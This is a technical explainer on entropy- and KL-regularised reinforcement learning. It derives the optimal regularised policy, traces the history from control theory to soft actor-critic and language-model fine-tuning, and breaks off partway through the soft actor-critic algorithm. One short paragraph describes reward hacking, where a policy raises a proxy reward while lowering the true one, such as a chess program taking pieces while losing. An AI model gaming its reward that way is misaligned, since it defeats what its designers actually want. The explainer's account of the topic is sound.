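# Entropy-regularised reinforcement learning: combining reward, imitation and exploration in one objective

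## Reinforcement learning and what a regulariser adds

Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high numerical score, called the reward. Engineers use it to train game players, robot controllers and chatbots. Entropy-regularised reinforcement learning adds a term to that score, called the regulariser, which depends on the probabilities with which the program picks its actions. The regulariser can raise the score when the program spreads out its choices, or lower it when the program strays from some reference behaviour. Since the reference often comes from recordings of people, the best behaviour under the combined score is a compromise between earning reward, imitating those people and varying its actions.

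### States, actions, rewards and policies

Reinforcement learning usually models a problem as a Markov decision process (MDP). *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the third chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook, gives the example of an office robot that collects empty drink cans. The robot's state is its battery level, high or low. At each step it can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one or, if the battery is low, go home and recharge. It then receives a reward and enters a new state. The reward is 1 for each can, and −3 if the battery dies during a search and someone has to rescue the robot. "Markov" means that the state contains all the information about the past that affects the future.

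A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. Comparing policies requires a single number for a whole stream of rewards, usually the discounted return, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount rate γ is between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever gives a return of 10. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return.

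The textbook leaves the robot's success rates as symbols, so the numbers here are invented. The robot collects an average of 2 cans each time it searches and 1 each time it waits. A search that starts on a high battery leaves it high 70% of the time, and a search that starts on a low battery ends in a rescue 40% of the time. With γ = 0.9, the best policy is to search when the battery is high and recharge when it is low, which gives an expected return of 15.75 starting from a high battery. If the robot instead waits once on a high battery and then follows the best policy, its expected return is 15.17.

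What if the robot mixes the two? It can only lose. The expected return of a random choice is a weighted average of the returns of the options, and an average cannot exceed the largest thing in it. A robot that waits one time in ten whenever its battery is high gets 15.29 instead of 15.75. Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning*, prove the general version: even when the competition includes policies that randomise and policies that consult the whole history, some policy that always takes one fixed action in each state is the best from every starting state at once. History drops out because of the Markov property, and randomness drops out because of the averaging. (The theorem covers a single agent that sees the full state. A rock-paper-scissors player has excellent reasons to randomise.)

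In an ordinary MDP, randomness doesn't help a policy, except to break ties. Resembling a person doesn't help either, unless that person is maximising the same reward. Otherwise, both properties have to be added to the objective.

A learner that does not yet know which actions earn high reward has to try some that look bad, so a designer can add randomness to the training procedure. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the simplest method, ε-greedy, in which the learner takes the action that looks best but, with a small probability ε, picks one at random instead. With two actions and ε = 0.1, the learner picks the worse-looking one 5% of the time, however bad it looks. The designer can also reduce ε to zero at the end, and the policy that training aims for stays as deterministic as before, whereas a regulariser changes that policy.

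### Entropy and KL divergence

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is: H(π) = −Σ π(a) log π(a), with the sum running over the actions. Suppose the robot, on a high battery, searches with probability 0.9 and waits with probability 0.1. With natural logarithms its entropy is

−(0.9 log 0.9 + 0.1 log 0.1) ≈ 0.325.

The policy's entropy is zero if the robot always searches, and reaches its maximum of log 2 ≈ 0.693 if the robot chooses each of the two actions with equal probability.

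The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares a policy with a reference policy π0: KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/π0(a)). It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. Taking the coin flip as the reference,

KL(π‖π0) = 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.368.

Swapping the two policies gives another number:

KL(π0‖π) = 0.5 log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.511.

KL is therefore not a distance in the everyday sense, and its two directions can give very different values. If the robot stops waiting altogether, KL(π‖π0) rises only to 0.693, while KL(π0‖π) goes to infinity. KL(π‖π0), the reverse KL, averages over what the trained policy does, so an action it has dropped adds nothing, but an action it takes that the reference almost never takes can add a lot. KL(π0‖π), the forward KL, averages over what the reference does, so it becomes large when the trained policy drops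 actions the reference takes. Some authors swap the two names, so the formula is a safer guide.

The two regularised objectives follow directly. One adds an entropy bonus with weight α at every step:

maximise E[ Σ γᵗ ( r(sₜ, aₜ) + α H(π(·|sₜ)) ) ].

The other subtracts a KL penalty with weight β:

maximise E[ Σ γᵗ ( r(sₜ, aₜ) − β KL(π(·|sₜ)‖π0(·|sₜ)) ) ].

A KL penalty for leaving the uniform policy is the same as an entropy bonus, up to a constant. In the example, the KL from the coin flip, 0.368, is 0.693 minus the policy's entropy, 0.325, and the same relation holds for any number of actions. Murphy accordingly presents maximum-entropy reinforcement learning as KL control with a uniform reference.

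Applying a regulariser with weight 1 to just the robot's high-battery decision is enough to change the optimal policy. Always searching, the best policy without a regulariser, earns no entropy bonus and scores 15.75. The coin flip has a lower expected return, 15.46, but an entropy bonus of 0.69 raises its score to 16.15. Suppose the regulariser is instead a KL penalty towards human operators who, on a high battery, left the robot waiting nine times in ten. Always searching then incurs a penalty of log 10 ≈ 2.30 and falls to 13.45, while copying the operators exactly incurs no penalty and scores 15.23. The optimum lies between always searching and the coin flip in the first case, and between always searching and copying in the second, and has a simple formula.

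### Imitation and rewards that go wrong

The most common way to get a reference policy from people is behaviour cloning, which uses supervised learning to predict the action the demonstrator took in each recorded state. It is simple and it scales. However, a small mistake can take the learner into states the demonstrator never visited, where the recordings offer little guidance, as Taricco (2026) explains in the review *Entropy Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

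Stating that problem precisely requires the occupancy measure, which is how often a policy visits each state, or each state-action pair, over time. For example, under its best policy, the can-collecting robot has a high battery about 77% of the time in the long run. Two policies can act similarly in the recorded states and still have very different occupancy measures, because small differences compound.

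Designers rarely have a formula for what they care about, the true reward, so they train on a measurable stand-in, the proxy reward. Reward hacking occurs when a policy raises the proxy in ways that lower the true reward. In Sutton and Barto's example, a chess program rewarded for taking pieces may find a way to take them while losing the game. Researchers often add a KL penalty partly in the hope that a policy that stays close to sensible human behaviour will find fewer tricks of this kind.

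### A short history

The mathematics came from control theory. In 2005 the physicist Hilbert Kappen, in *A linear theory for control of non-linear stochastic systems*, studied how to steer systems subject to random noise. The equation for the best controls is normally nonlinear and impractical to solve in many dimensions. Kappen showed that if steering is penalised lightly in exactly those directions where noise is large, a logarithmic change of variables makes the equation linear. The solution can then be estimated by simulating random paths without any steering and weighting them by how well they turn out. Noise plays the role that temperature plays in physics, and it affects the best way to steer. A particle that must pass through one of two slits should at first head for the middle and choose a slit only when it gets close, since the noise may well push it towards one of them without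 any steering.

Emanuel Todorov did the corresponding thing for discrete states in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (2006). Todorov started from a Markov chain that runs on its own and let the controller rescale its transition probabilities, with a penalty equal to the KL divergence from the uncontrolled chain. This is plainly recognisable as the modern KL penalty, with the uncontrolled chain as the reference policy. The controller cannot use any transition that has probability zero in the uncontrolled chain. An exponential transformation makes the equation for the optimal values linear, and the best transition probabilities are the uncontrolled ones multiplied by a factor that grows with the value of the next state. KL was a convenient choice but not the only workable one. Dvijotham and Todorov (2012), in *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control*, extended the theory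 to the Rényi divergences, which include KL as a special case.

Entropy entered imitation learning separately, through inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to recover the reward that a demonstrator seems to be pursuing. Many rewards fit any set of demonstrations. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) addresses this by choosing the distribution over whole courses of action that matches the demonstrator's average behaviour and is otherwise as spread out as possible. Courses with higher reward are exponentially more likely, but worse ones keep some probability, which suits real demonstrations because they contain mistakes. Entropy serves here to avoid predictions more confident than the data allow, rather than to encourage exploration. The same group's *Navigate Like a Cabbie* applied the approach to the routes of more than 25 taxi drivers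 over more than 100,000 miles, and inferred a driver's next turn, the route to a known destination, and the destination itself from part of a trip.

Researchers began combining these lines of work with deep learning around 2017. Soft Q-learning used a neural network to estimate the best achievable sum of future reward and entropy. In *Soft Actor-Critic*, Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues then trained a separate policy network on the same kind of objective, and their algorithm became a standard method for simulated and real robots. They credited the entropy term with wider exploration and with policies that retain several good solutions.

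Language-model developers then adopted KL-regularised methods. In their setting, the model is the policy, the text so far is the state, and the action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. The reference is usually a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, which has learned from an enormous quantity of human writing. Developers became concerned about entropy again when they began training models on problems with checkable answers. In *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) show that many standard training algorithms lower entropy by themselves, so the model learns from an ever narrower range of its own attempts. They argue for monitoring and controlling entropy throughout training. It is less clear whether this requires an explicit entropy bonus, since the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) cites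 strong results both with and without one.

### Entropy of what?

Such results are hard to compare partly because "entropy" refers to several quantities. In the July 2026 review, Taricco sorts the literature by the object whose entropy is measured. The main objects are listed below.

| Entropy of | A high value means | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Actions in a given state | The policy spreads its choices at that step | Whether the choices lead anywhere new |
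| Trajectories (whole sequences of states and actions) | Many different courses of events are likely | Whether the variety comes from the policy or from chance in the environment |
| Visited states, or states and actions | The policy covers much of the environment | Whether the places it covers matter for the task |
| Next tokens | The language model is unsure how to continue | Whether the doubt concerns ideas or wording |
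| Complete responses | The model gives many different answers | Whether the answers are any good |

The quantities in the first and third rows can differ greatly. Suppose a walker starts in the middle of a long corridor and flips a coin before every step to choose a direction. Its action entropy is as high as it can be, but after 100 steps it is typically only about 10 paces from where it began. A second walker flips a coin only at the starting point and then keeps going the same way. Its action entropy is zero everywhere else, yet it always gets 100 paces away, and over many runs it covers both ends. *A general Markov decision process formalism for action-state entropy-regularized reward maximization* (Grytskyy, Ramírez-Ruiz and Moreno-Bote, 2023) combines both quantities in one objective, with separate weights on a bonus for rare actions and a bonus for rare states. Earlier methods correspond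 to particular settings of the two weights, such as soft actor-critic, which has only the action bonus.

The same issue arises one level higher in language models. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* concludes that entropy regularisation should work on tokens rather than sequences, because tokens where a model plans or changes direction have higher entropy than tokens that carry out a step. That is a sound reason for acting on tokens, but it does not make token entropy a good measure of the range of solutions that developers usually hope to preserve. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) splits the entropy of a model's valid correct responses into variety in the solution strategy and variety in how a given strategy is written out. A model that uses four proofs equally often, and always words each the same way, has the same response entropy, log 4, as a model that uses one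 proof with four equally likely wordings. A fall in the total is just as ambiguous, since the model may have stopped making mistakes or stopped using three of the proofs.

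## How one objective splits into reward, imitation and exploration

Take a single decision with a finite list of actions. The robot chooses once, collects its reward and stops, so a policy is just one probability per action. With a KL penalty and an entropy bonus both in place, the objective is

J(π) = E[r] − β KL(π‖π0) + α H(π),

where E is the average over actions drawn from π. The KL divergence is the average of log π − log π0, and the average of −log π is the entropy, so every KL penalty has an entropy bonus inside it. Writing the pieces separately gives

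J(π) = E[r] + β E[log π0] + (α + β) H(π).

The objective splits into reward, imitation and exploration. The imitation part is high when π takes actions that are likely under the reference policy. The exploration part is high when π spreads its probability over many actions, and both regularisers add to the weight on this part.

Teh, Bapst and colleagues (2017), in *Distral*, used this split to train agents on several related tasks at once. Their reference is a shared policy that learns from all the tasks, and log π0 works as an extra reward for actions that are common across them. Because the reference keeps learning, it can come to match the policy it restrains, which reduces the KL penalty to zero. Both policies may then settle on one fixed way of solving the easiest task before the agents have found any reward in the harder ones. The researchers therefore added a separate entropy bonus,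 weighted by α, which doesn't vanish when the β-weighted KL penalty does.

Suppose a demonstrator chooses among three actions with probabilities π0 = (0.70, 0.25, 0.05), and the actions have rewards r = (0, 0.5, 1). The demonstrator usually picks the worst action and rarely picks the best, so copying it earns only 0.175 on average, compared with 1 for always taking the third action.

### Deriving the optimum

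The reward and imitation parts are linear in the probabilities, and entropy is strictly concave, so J has a single peak. To find it, add a term with a Lagrange multiplier λ that forces the probabilities to sum to one:

L = Σ π(a) [ r(a) + β log π0(a) − (α + β) log π(a) ] + λ (1 − Σ π(a)).

At the peak, the derivative with respect to each π(a) is zero:

r(a) + β log π0(a) − (α + β)(log π(a) + 1) − λ = 0.

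Solving for log π(a) gives (r(a) + β log π0(a))/(α + β) plus a constant that is the same for every action. Taking exponentials, and choosing the constant so that the probabilities sum to one, gives the optimal regularised policy:

π*(a) = π0(a)^(β/(α+β)) · exp(r(a)/(α+β)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of the numerators over all actions. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, derive the same formula for language models, using α for the total entropy weight that is α + β here. (Their appendix has a few sign slips, but the final formula is right.)

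With α = 0 and β = 1, the three numerators are 0.70, 0.25·e^0.5 ≈ 0.41 and 0.05·e ≈ 0.14. Dividing each by their sum, about 1.25, gives probabilities of 0.56, 0.33 and 0.11. The table compares this policy with the demonstrator's and with the policies from two other weight settings.

| Policy | Probabilities | Expected reward | Entropy | KL(π‖π0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator, π0 | 0.70, 0.25, 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.75 | 0 |
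| α = 0, β = 1 | 0.56, 0.33, 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.93 | 0.05 |
| α = 0, β = 0.2 | 0.06, 0.27, 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.59 |
| α = 0.8, β = 0.2 | 0.25, 0.34, 0.41 | 0.58 | 1.08 | 0.70 |

Cutting β from 1 to 0.2 moves most of the probability to the third action. Adding an entropy bonus of 0.8 then spreads the probability almost evenly (the maximum entropy for three actions is 1.10) and lowers the expected reward by about a quarter. It also brings the policy closer to the demonstrator, since some probability moves from the third action to the first.

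### What the weights do

Dividing the formula for one action by the formula for another removes Z:

π*(a)/π*(b) = (π0(a)/π0(b))^(β/(α+β)) · exp((r(a) − r(b))/(α+β)).

Only differences in reward matter, so adding 10 to every reward changes nothing. Multiplying every reward by 10 has the same effect as dividing both weights by 10. A KL weight of 0.1 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the reward. For this reason, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) rescaled their learned reward to mean 0 and variance 1 in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early OpenAI paper on training language models from human judgements.

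If two actions earn the same reward, the exponential factor cancels from the ratio of their probabilities. With α = 0, the exponent on the reference ratio is 1, so the two actions keep the ratio they had under the reference, whatever the value of β. This matters when language models train on mathematics problems, where every correct answer typically earns 1. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, point out that lowering β can never make a rare correct answer more likely relative to a common one. If the model starts out 14 times as likely to use one correct proof as another, the ratio at the optimum is still 14. An entropy bonus reduces this ratio. With α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, it falls to 14^0.2, or about 1.7. *Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization* (2025) uses this effect to preserve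 a wider range of correct solutions. Lowering β and raising α therefore have different effects, even though both weaken the influence of the reference.

When two answers differ in reward, a small β magnifies the difference in their probabilities. GX-Chen and colleagues consider two answers that are equally likely under the reference and differ in reward by 0.1. At β = 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, the optimum favours the better answer by a factor of e^100, or roughly 10^43. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares three training runs on mathematics problems, with the reward gap between right and wrong answers set to 5,000, 2,000 and 200 times β. Accuracy levelled off soonest at the highest ratio, while the lowest ratio slowed learning and gave a lower final accuracy. Even the lowest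 ratio multiplies the odds of a right answer by e^200 at the optimum, so the three optima are practically identical. The differences between the runs must come from how training approaches the optimum, which the formula doesn't describe.

The extreme cases follow from the same ratio:

- **Both weights near zero.** The policy takes the action with the highest reward. If several actions tie and α = 0, they share the probability in the proportions they had under the reference.
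- **Large β, fixed α.** The exponent on π0 approaches 1 and the reward factor approaches 1, so the policy copies the reference.
- **Large α, fixed β.** The exponent on π0 approaches 0 and the policy chooses uniformly.

If the entropy and KL weights both grow large in a fixed proportion, the optimal policy approaches a flattened version of the demonstrator's policy and doesn't reproduce it exactly. When the entropy weight is four times the KL weight, for example, the demonstrator's probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 become roughly 0.42, 0.34 and 0.25.

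*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that even when α is large, the uniform choice covers only the actions that the reference allows, because any positive β keeps the probability of all other actions at zero.

With a uniform reference over n actions, the imitation part is the constant −β log n, which is why the KL penalty towards a coin flip acted as an entropy bonus. For the three actions here, a uniform reference with β = 1 and α = 0 gives probabilities proportional to e^r, or about 0.19, 0.31 and 0.51. So an entropy bonus can be read as imitating someone who picks at random. *Information asymmetry in KL-regularized RL* (2019) questions using a uniform reference by default when there are many possible actions. The language model that Ziegler and colleagues trained chose from 50,257 tokens at each step, and choosing among them at random produces gibberish.

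### Likelihood without entropy

Adding the imitation part, an average log-probability under the reference, to the reward is not enough to mix reward with imitation. The sum E[r] + β E[log π0] equals Σ π(a) [r(a) + β log π0(a)], which is the average of a modified reward, so the best policy always takes one action, as it does with reward alone.

With β = 1 the modified rewards are −0.36, −0.89 and −2.00, so the policy always takes the first action. Lowering β to 0.2 makes them −0.07, 0.22 and 0.40, so the policy always takes the third. For β between about 0.31 and 0.49, it always takes the second. No value of β gives a mixture of actions. Even with every reward set to zero, the policy always takes the first action, although the demonstrator takes it only 70% of the time.

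The likelihood term alone favours the demonstrator's typical actions. Reproducing the spread of the demonstrator's actions also requires the right amount of entropy. With no reward, the optimal policy is proportional to π0^(β/(α+β)), and it equals π0 only if the total weight on entropy, α+β, is exactly β. The KL penalty supplies an entropy weight of β.

Behaviour cloning maximises the average of log π over the demonstrator's actions, and its optimum is the demonstrator's whole distribution. The likelihood term instead averages log π0 over the learner's own actions, so a learner can score well by repeating the most probable action under π0.

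Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) met this problem in *Sequence Tutor*, where they trained a neural network to write melodies, first on existing music and then with rewards for following rules of music theory. The simplest version of their method added log π0 to the reward and learned a deterministic policy, which is poorly suited to composing. They had to restore randomness afterwards by sampling notes according to their estimated values. In the KL version, the entropy term makes the optimal policy itself random.

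The imitation part can also be read as a second reward. Suppose the demonstrator was pursuing some reward r0 with an entropy bonus of weight β. Then π0 is proportional to exp(r0/β), and β log π0 equals r0 minus a constant. *Residual Policy Gradient* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) shows that maximising r with a KL penalty is then the same as maximising r + r0 with an entropy bonus. However, this requires the demonstrator's action probabilities to follow that formula exactly, and there is no reason to expect real demonstrators to do so. The paper therefore gives log π0 and entropy separate weights.

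Experiments compared separate weights for imitation and exploration with an ordinary KL penalty on simulated robots that had to keep an existing skill while meeting a new requirement. A four-legged robot that also had to move sideways reached a total reward of 5,568 with separate weights and 4,019 with the KL penalty. A running robot that had to spare one joint scored nearly the same with both, at 5,488 and 5,418. A hopping robot scored 4,401 with separate weights and 3,864 with the KL penalty, but the original policy had scored 5,134, so both methods made it worse. The evidence for separate weights is modest because the scores come from the best checkpoints of five runs, with a large spread for the four-legged robot, and a method with two adjustable weights has more chances to hit a good setting than one with a single weight.

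The case is stronger for language models. Suppose 80% of raters prefer one answer and 20% prefer another. The standard way of turning preferences into rewards gives the two answers rewards that differ by log 4. If the reference model gives both answers equal probability and β = 0.1, the optimal policy makes the majority's answer 4^10 times as likely as the other, or about a million to one. Slocum and colleagues note that a total entropy weight of 1 would restore the 80/20 split, while a separate weight on log π0 could still keep the model close to its reference.

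A 7-billion-parameter model was trained on human preferences with β = 0.1 and various entropy weights, using a supervised method that has the same optimum as the combined objective. The usual remedy for repetitive output is to sample each token more randomly by raising the temperature. At a temperature of 1.4, the ordinary model's stories became more varied but were full of non-words. Doubling the total entropy weight in training increased variety by a similar amount with much less damage. It also helped on hard mathematics problems when the model had many attempts, though the ordinary model remained better on easier problems with a single attempt. Very large entropy weights lowered quality too. The best results came from weights well below 1, possibly because much of the disagreement among raters is noise that a model shouldn't reproduce.

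### The optimum as a target distribution

The formula for π* also gives the exact amount by which any other policy falls short. Taking logarithms, r + β log π0 equals (α + β)(log π* + log Z) for every action. Substituting this into the objective gives

J(π) = (α + β) [ log Z − KL(π‖π*) ].

Z doesn't depend on π, so maximising the regularised reward is the same as minimising the KL divergence from π to π*. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022) prove this for α = 0 in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*.

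In the example with α = 0 and β = 1, the best possible score is log Z = 0.222. Copying the demonstrator scores 0.175, and the shortfall of 0.047 equals the demonstrator's divergence from π*. Always taking the third action earns the full reward of 1 but incurs a penalty of log 20 ≈ 3.00, for a score of −2.00. The shortfall of 2.22 again equals the policy's divergence from π*.

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty therefore fits the policy to a target distribution. When α = 0, this target has the form of Bayes' rule, with π0 as the prior and exp(r/β) as the likelihood. If a trained model gives the same answer every time, the cause may be the training or the target, and GX-Chen and colleagues argue that with common settings it is often the target. They also show that a policy restricted to a single bell curve settles on one peak of a two-peaked target, because reverse KL heavily penalises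 probability in the gap between the peaks. A policy that can assign any probability to each option can match both peaks.

Korbak and colleagues see a limitation in the targets this method can express. A designer might want half of a model's texts about people to mention women. That is a property of the whole collection, but a reward scores one text at a time. A reward can still produce any target distribution p within the reference's support, because β log(p/π0) makes p the optimum. But writing down that reward requires knowing how far the model already departs from the desired balance. The methods they compare with KL control start from the target distribution instead.

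The shortfall also differs from lost reward. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) studies a learner that has to discover the rewards by trying actions, and measures its total shortfall on the regularised objective. A learner can keep that total very low without coming close to the highest possible plain reward. In the example, a learner that has found π* for β = 1 has no shortfall, but it earns a reward of 0.27 when it could earn 1.

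### A fixed weight or a fixed budget

A designer can also cap the divergence instead of penalising it, by maximising E[r] subject to KL(π‖π0) ≤ ε. The Lagrange multiplier for the cap is then β, and it takes the value that makes the divergence equal to ε. The optimum has the same form as before, with α = 0.

In the example, a weight of 1 corresponds to a KL divergence budget of 0.05 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and a weight of 0.2 to 1.59 nats. Always taking the third action gives a KL divergence of 3.00 nats, so any budget above that has no effect and the matching weight is zero. With a budget of zero, the policy must copy the demonstrator exactly, which no finite weight achieves here. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) proves a similar correspondence for language models and notes that the matching weight generally depends on the prompt, the reward and the base model.

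A fixed weight and a fixed divergence budget respond differently to the scale of the rewards. With a weight of β = 0.2, the policy keeps moving as long as each extra nat of divergence adds at least 0.2 of reward, so halving all the rewards reduces the optimal divergence from 1.59 to 0.42 nats. With a budget of 1.59 nats, halving the rewards leaves the optimal policy unchanged, which is convenient when the scale of a learned reward is arbitrary.

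The same property can be a drawback. If the rewards shrink to 0, 0.005 and 0.01, the differences between them could easily be errors in a learned reward. With β = 0.2, the policy then barely moves from the demonstrator. With the budget, it still uses all 1.59 nats and takes the third action 66% of the time to gain about 0.006 in reward. With many prompts, a single weight allows large changes only where they add a lot of reward, while a separate budget for each prompt allows the same amount of change everywhere.

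A budget has the advantage of limiting how much reward the policy can gain. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) shows that with a budget of K nats, the gain over the reference is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t, where σ reflects how widely rewards vary under the reference. Minimising this bound over t gives σ√(2K), so quadrupling the budget only doubles the limit. For rewards between 0 and 1, σ is at most 0.5, so a budget of 1.59 nats limits the gain to 0.89. The policy in the example gains 0.63.

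All of this describes the optimum, but training runs often stop before reaching it. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences. The optimum is unique, so at least some of those runs hadn't reached it. In a test with a known reward, they estimated the optimal policy's reward by drawing many continuations from the original model and weighting each by exp(r/β). After two million training episodes, there was still a clear gap between the trained model and this estimate, which longer training largely closed.

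For some experiments they therefore set a target divergence and adjusted β during training by at most 2% per update, raising it when the divergence was too high and lowering it when it was too low. Their targets were 10 nats for cheerful text and 6 for vivid description. *Pixelis* (2026), a system for reasoning about images, uses a more elaborate controller that also responds to accumulated error and to the latest change. Its target range is 0.10 to 0.20 per token, so unlike a simple cap, it also pushes the policy away from the reference when the two are too close.

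Some developers have dropped the KL penalty. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites large-scale runs that improved reasoning without it. If such a run also has no entropy bonus, the optimal policy simply maximises reward. But training starts at the reference policy and rarely continues to convergence, so the policy typically stays fairly close to the reference, as Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville observe in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026). The length of training in those runs therefore partly controls how far the policy moves from the reference, as β would if there were a penalty.

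## Decisions over many steps: soft values and the algorithms that use them

A single decision depends only on the action's immediate reward and the regulariser. Over many steps, an action also affects the next state, and therefore later rewards and penalties. The one-step formula still applies if we replace the reward with a total that includes these later rewards and penalties.

### The soft Bellman equations

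Suppose a task has a fixed number of steps and a KL penalty with weight β. At the last step nothing follows, so the best achievable score in a state s is the one-step result, β log Σ π0(a|s) exp(r(s,a)/β). This is the soft value of the state, V(s). One step earlier, an action earns its own reward and leads to a state with a soft value from the previous calculation. The sum of the two, Q(s,a), now plays the role of the reward. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, work backwards in this way to equations that hold at every step. With a discount rate γ they are

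Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)],

V(s) = β log Σ π0(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/β),

π*(a|s) = π0(a|s) exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/β),

where E averages over the possible next states s′. The first two are the soft Bellman equations. If a task has no last step, a planner can start from any guess at V and apply them over and over. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.9 the error falls below 1% of its starting size after 44 passes.

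The ordinary Bellman equations use the largest Q(s,a) in place of the logarithm. If two actions have Q values of 1 and 0 and are equally likely under the reference, the soft value is 0.51 for β = 10, 0.62 for β = 1, 0.93 for β = 0.1 and 0.99 for β = 0.01. It approaches the reference's average of 0.5 as the penalty weight β grows, and the maximum of 1 as β shrinks. In general, V(s) never exceeds the largest Q(s,a), and it falls short by at most β log(1/π0(a|s)), where a is the best action. This gap vanishes as β falls to zero, which recovers ordinary planning among the actions that the reference allows.

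The exact shortfall of a policy carries over as well. In the form used by Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, it is

V*(s) − V^π(s) = β E[ Σ γᵗ KL(π(·|sₜ)‖π*(·|sₜ)) ],

where V* is the best regularised score from s and V^π is the score of the policy π. The average runs over the states that π itself visits, so a policy loses nothing by differing from the optimum in states it never reaches.

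### Why an entropy bonus favours open options

With an entropy bonus and no KL penalty, the same argument gives V(s) = α log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/α). In a two-step task with no rewards and no discounting, suppose the agent first chooses between going left, to a state with ten actions, and going right, to a state with one. The soft value is α log 10 on the left and α log 1 = 0 on the right. The odds of left over right are therefore exp(log 10) = 10, so the optimal policy goes left 10 times out of 11, whatever the value of α.

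This policy takes each of the 11 complete routes equally often, for a total entropy of log 11 ≈ 2.40. A policy that flipped a coin at the first step would be as random as possible in every state, but its total would be only 1.84, because half the time it would arrive where there is nothing to choose. So the bonus favours states with many options, as well as random moves. Access to the ten actions is worth as much as a reward of α log 10, or about 2.3α. If the right branch paid exactly that, the policy would take both branches equally often. (Ten buttons that all open the same door still count as ten options.)

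A KL penalty towards the uniform policy gives a different result here. Choosing uniformly incurs no penalty in either state, so both soft values are zero and the policy is equally likely to go to either state. The two regularisers differ by the logarithm of the number of actions. In a single decision this is a constant that doesn't affect the policy, but in this task it varies from state to state, and the policy can influence which state comes next.

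### Planning as inference, and its trouble with luck

The exponentials in the soft Bellman equations can also be interpreted statistically. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, assigns each step an imaginary event, "this step was optimal", with probability exp(r/β). (Subtracting the largest possible reward from all rewards keeps these probabilities at or below 1.) Planning then becomes inferring which actions the agent probably took, given that every step was optimal.

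By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of a trajectory is proportional to its probability under the reference policy times exp(total reward/β). If the environment is deterministic, the inferred actions follow the optimal regularised policy exactly, and V(s)/β is the logarithm of the probability that all remaining steps are optimal.

When the environment involves chance, inference gives a different equation:

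Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + β log E[exp(V(s′)/β)].

The exponential gives the best outcomes far too much weight. Suppose a safe action earns a reward of 2.5, while a gamble earns 10 with probability 1% and nothing otherwise, for an average of 0.1. With β = 1 and a reference policy that picks each action half the time, the gamble's Q value under this equation is log(0.99 + 0.01·e¹⁰) ≈ 5.4, so the inferred policy gambles 95% of the time.

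Conditioning on success changes beliefs about luck as well as about actions. Given that the agent gambled and that the step was optimal, the probability that the gamble paid off rises from 1% to 99.6%. Similarly, lottery players are common among people who became rich overnight, but that doesn't make buying a ticket a good decision. Levine describes the resulting policy as one for an agent that can change its environment's dynamics, with a penalty for large changes. In Todorov's early work, the controller could do this because it chose the transition probabilities, so the exponential average was correct.

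The repair uses variational inference, which approximates a complicated distribution by the closest member of a simpler family. Levine restricts the family to distributions that keep the environment's true dynamics, so only the policy can vary. The environment's probabilities then cancel out of the KL divergence, leaving expected reward plus the regulariser, and the value of the next state is again the ordinary average E[V(s′)]. In the example, the policy now gambles 8% of the time.

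Liu adds a statistical reason to prefer the variational version. A large reward too rare to appear in the data can completely change the policy that exact inference gives. Liu proves that when H/β = 32, where H = 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps that matter, any estimate of that policy can be wrong by 0.3 on average in the probability of an action, even with nearly 3 million samples of each state-action pair. In simulations with smaller values of H/β, eight samples per pair brought the variational policy's average error below 0.1.

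### Soft actor-critic

The soft Bellman equations need a sum over all actions and a value for every state, both of which are impractical for a robot that sets continuous motor commands in response to camera images. Soft actor-critic instead uses two kinds of neural network, a critic that estimates Q(s,a) and an actor that is the policy.

Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, start from a procedure that alternates between working out the soft values of the current policy and improving the policy in light of them. They prove that with finitely many actions and exact calculations, this converges to the best policy in the chosen class. The practical algorithm takes small, approximate steps of both kinds:

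1. The actor samples an action, and the program stores the state, action, reward and next state in a memory known as the replay buffer.
2. The program draws a batch of past transitions from the buffer. For each one, the actor samples a fresh action a′ in the next state s′, and the program computes a target, y = r + γ(Q̄(s′,a′) − α log π(a′|s′)).
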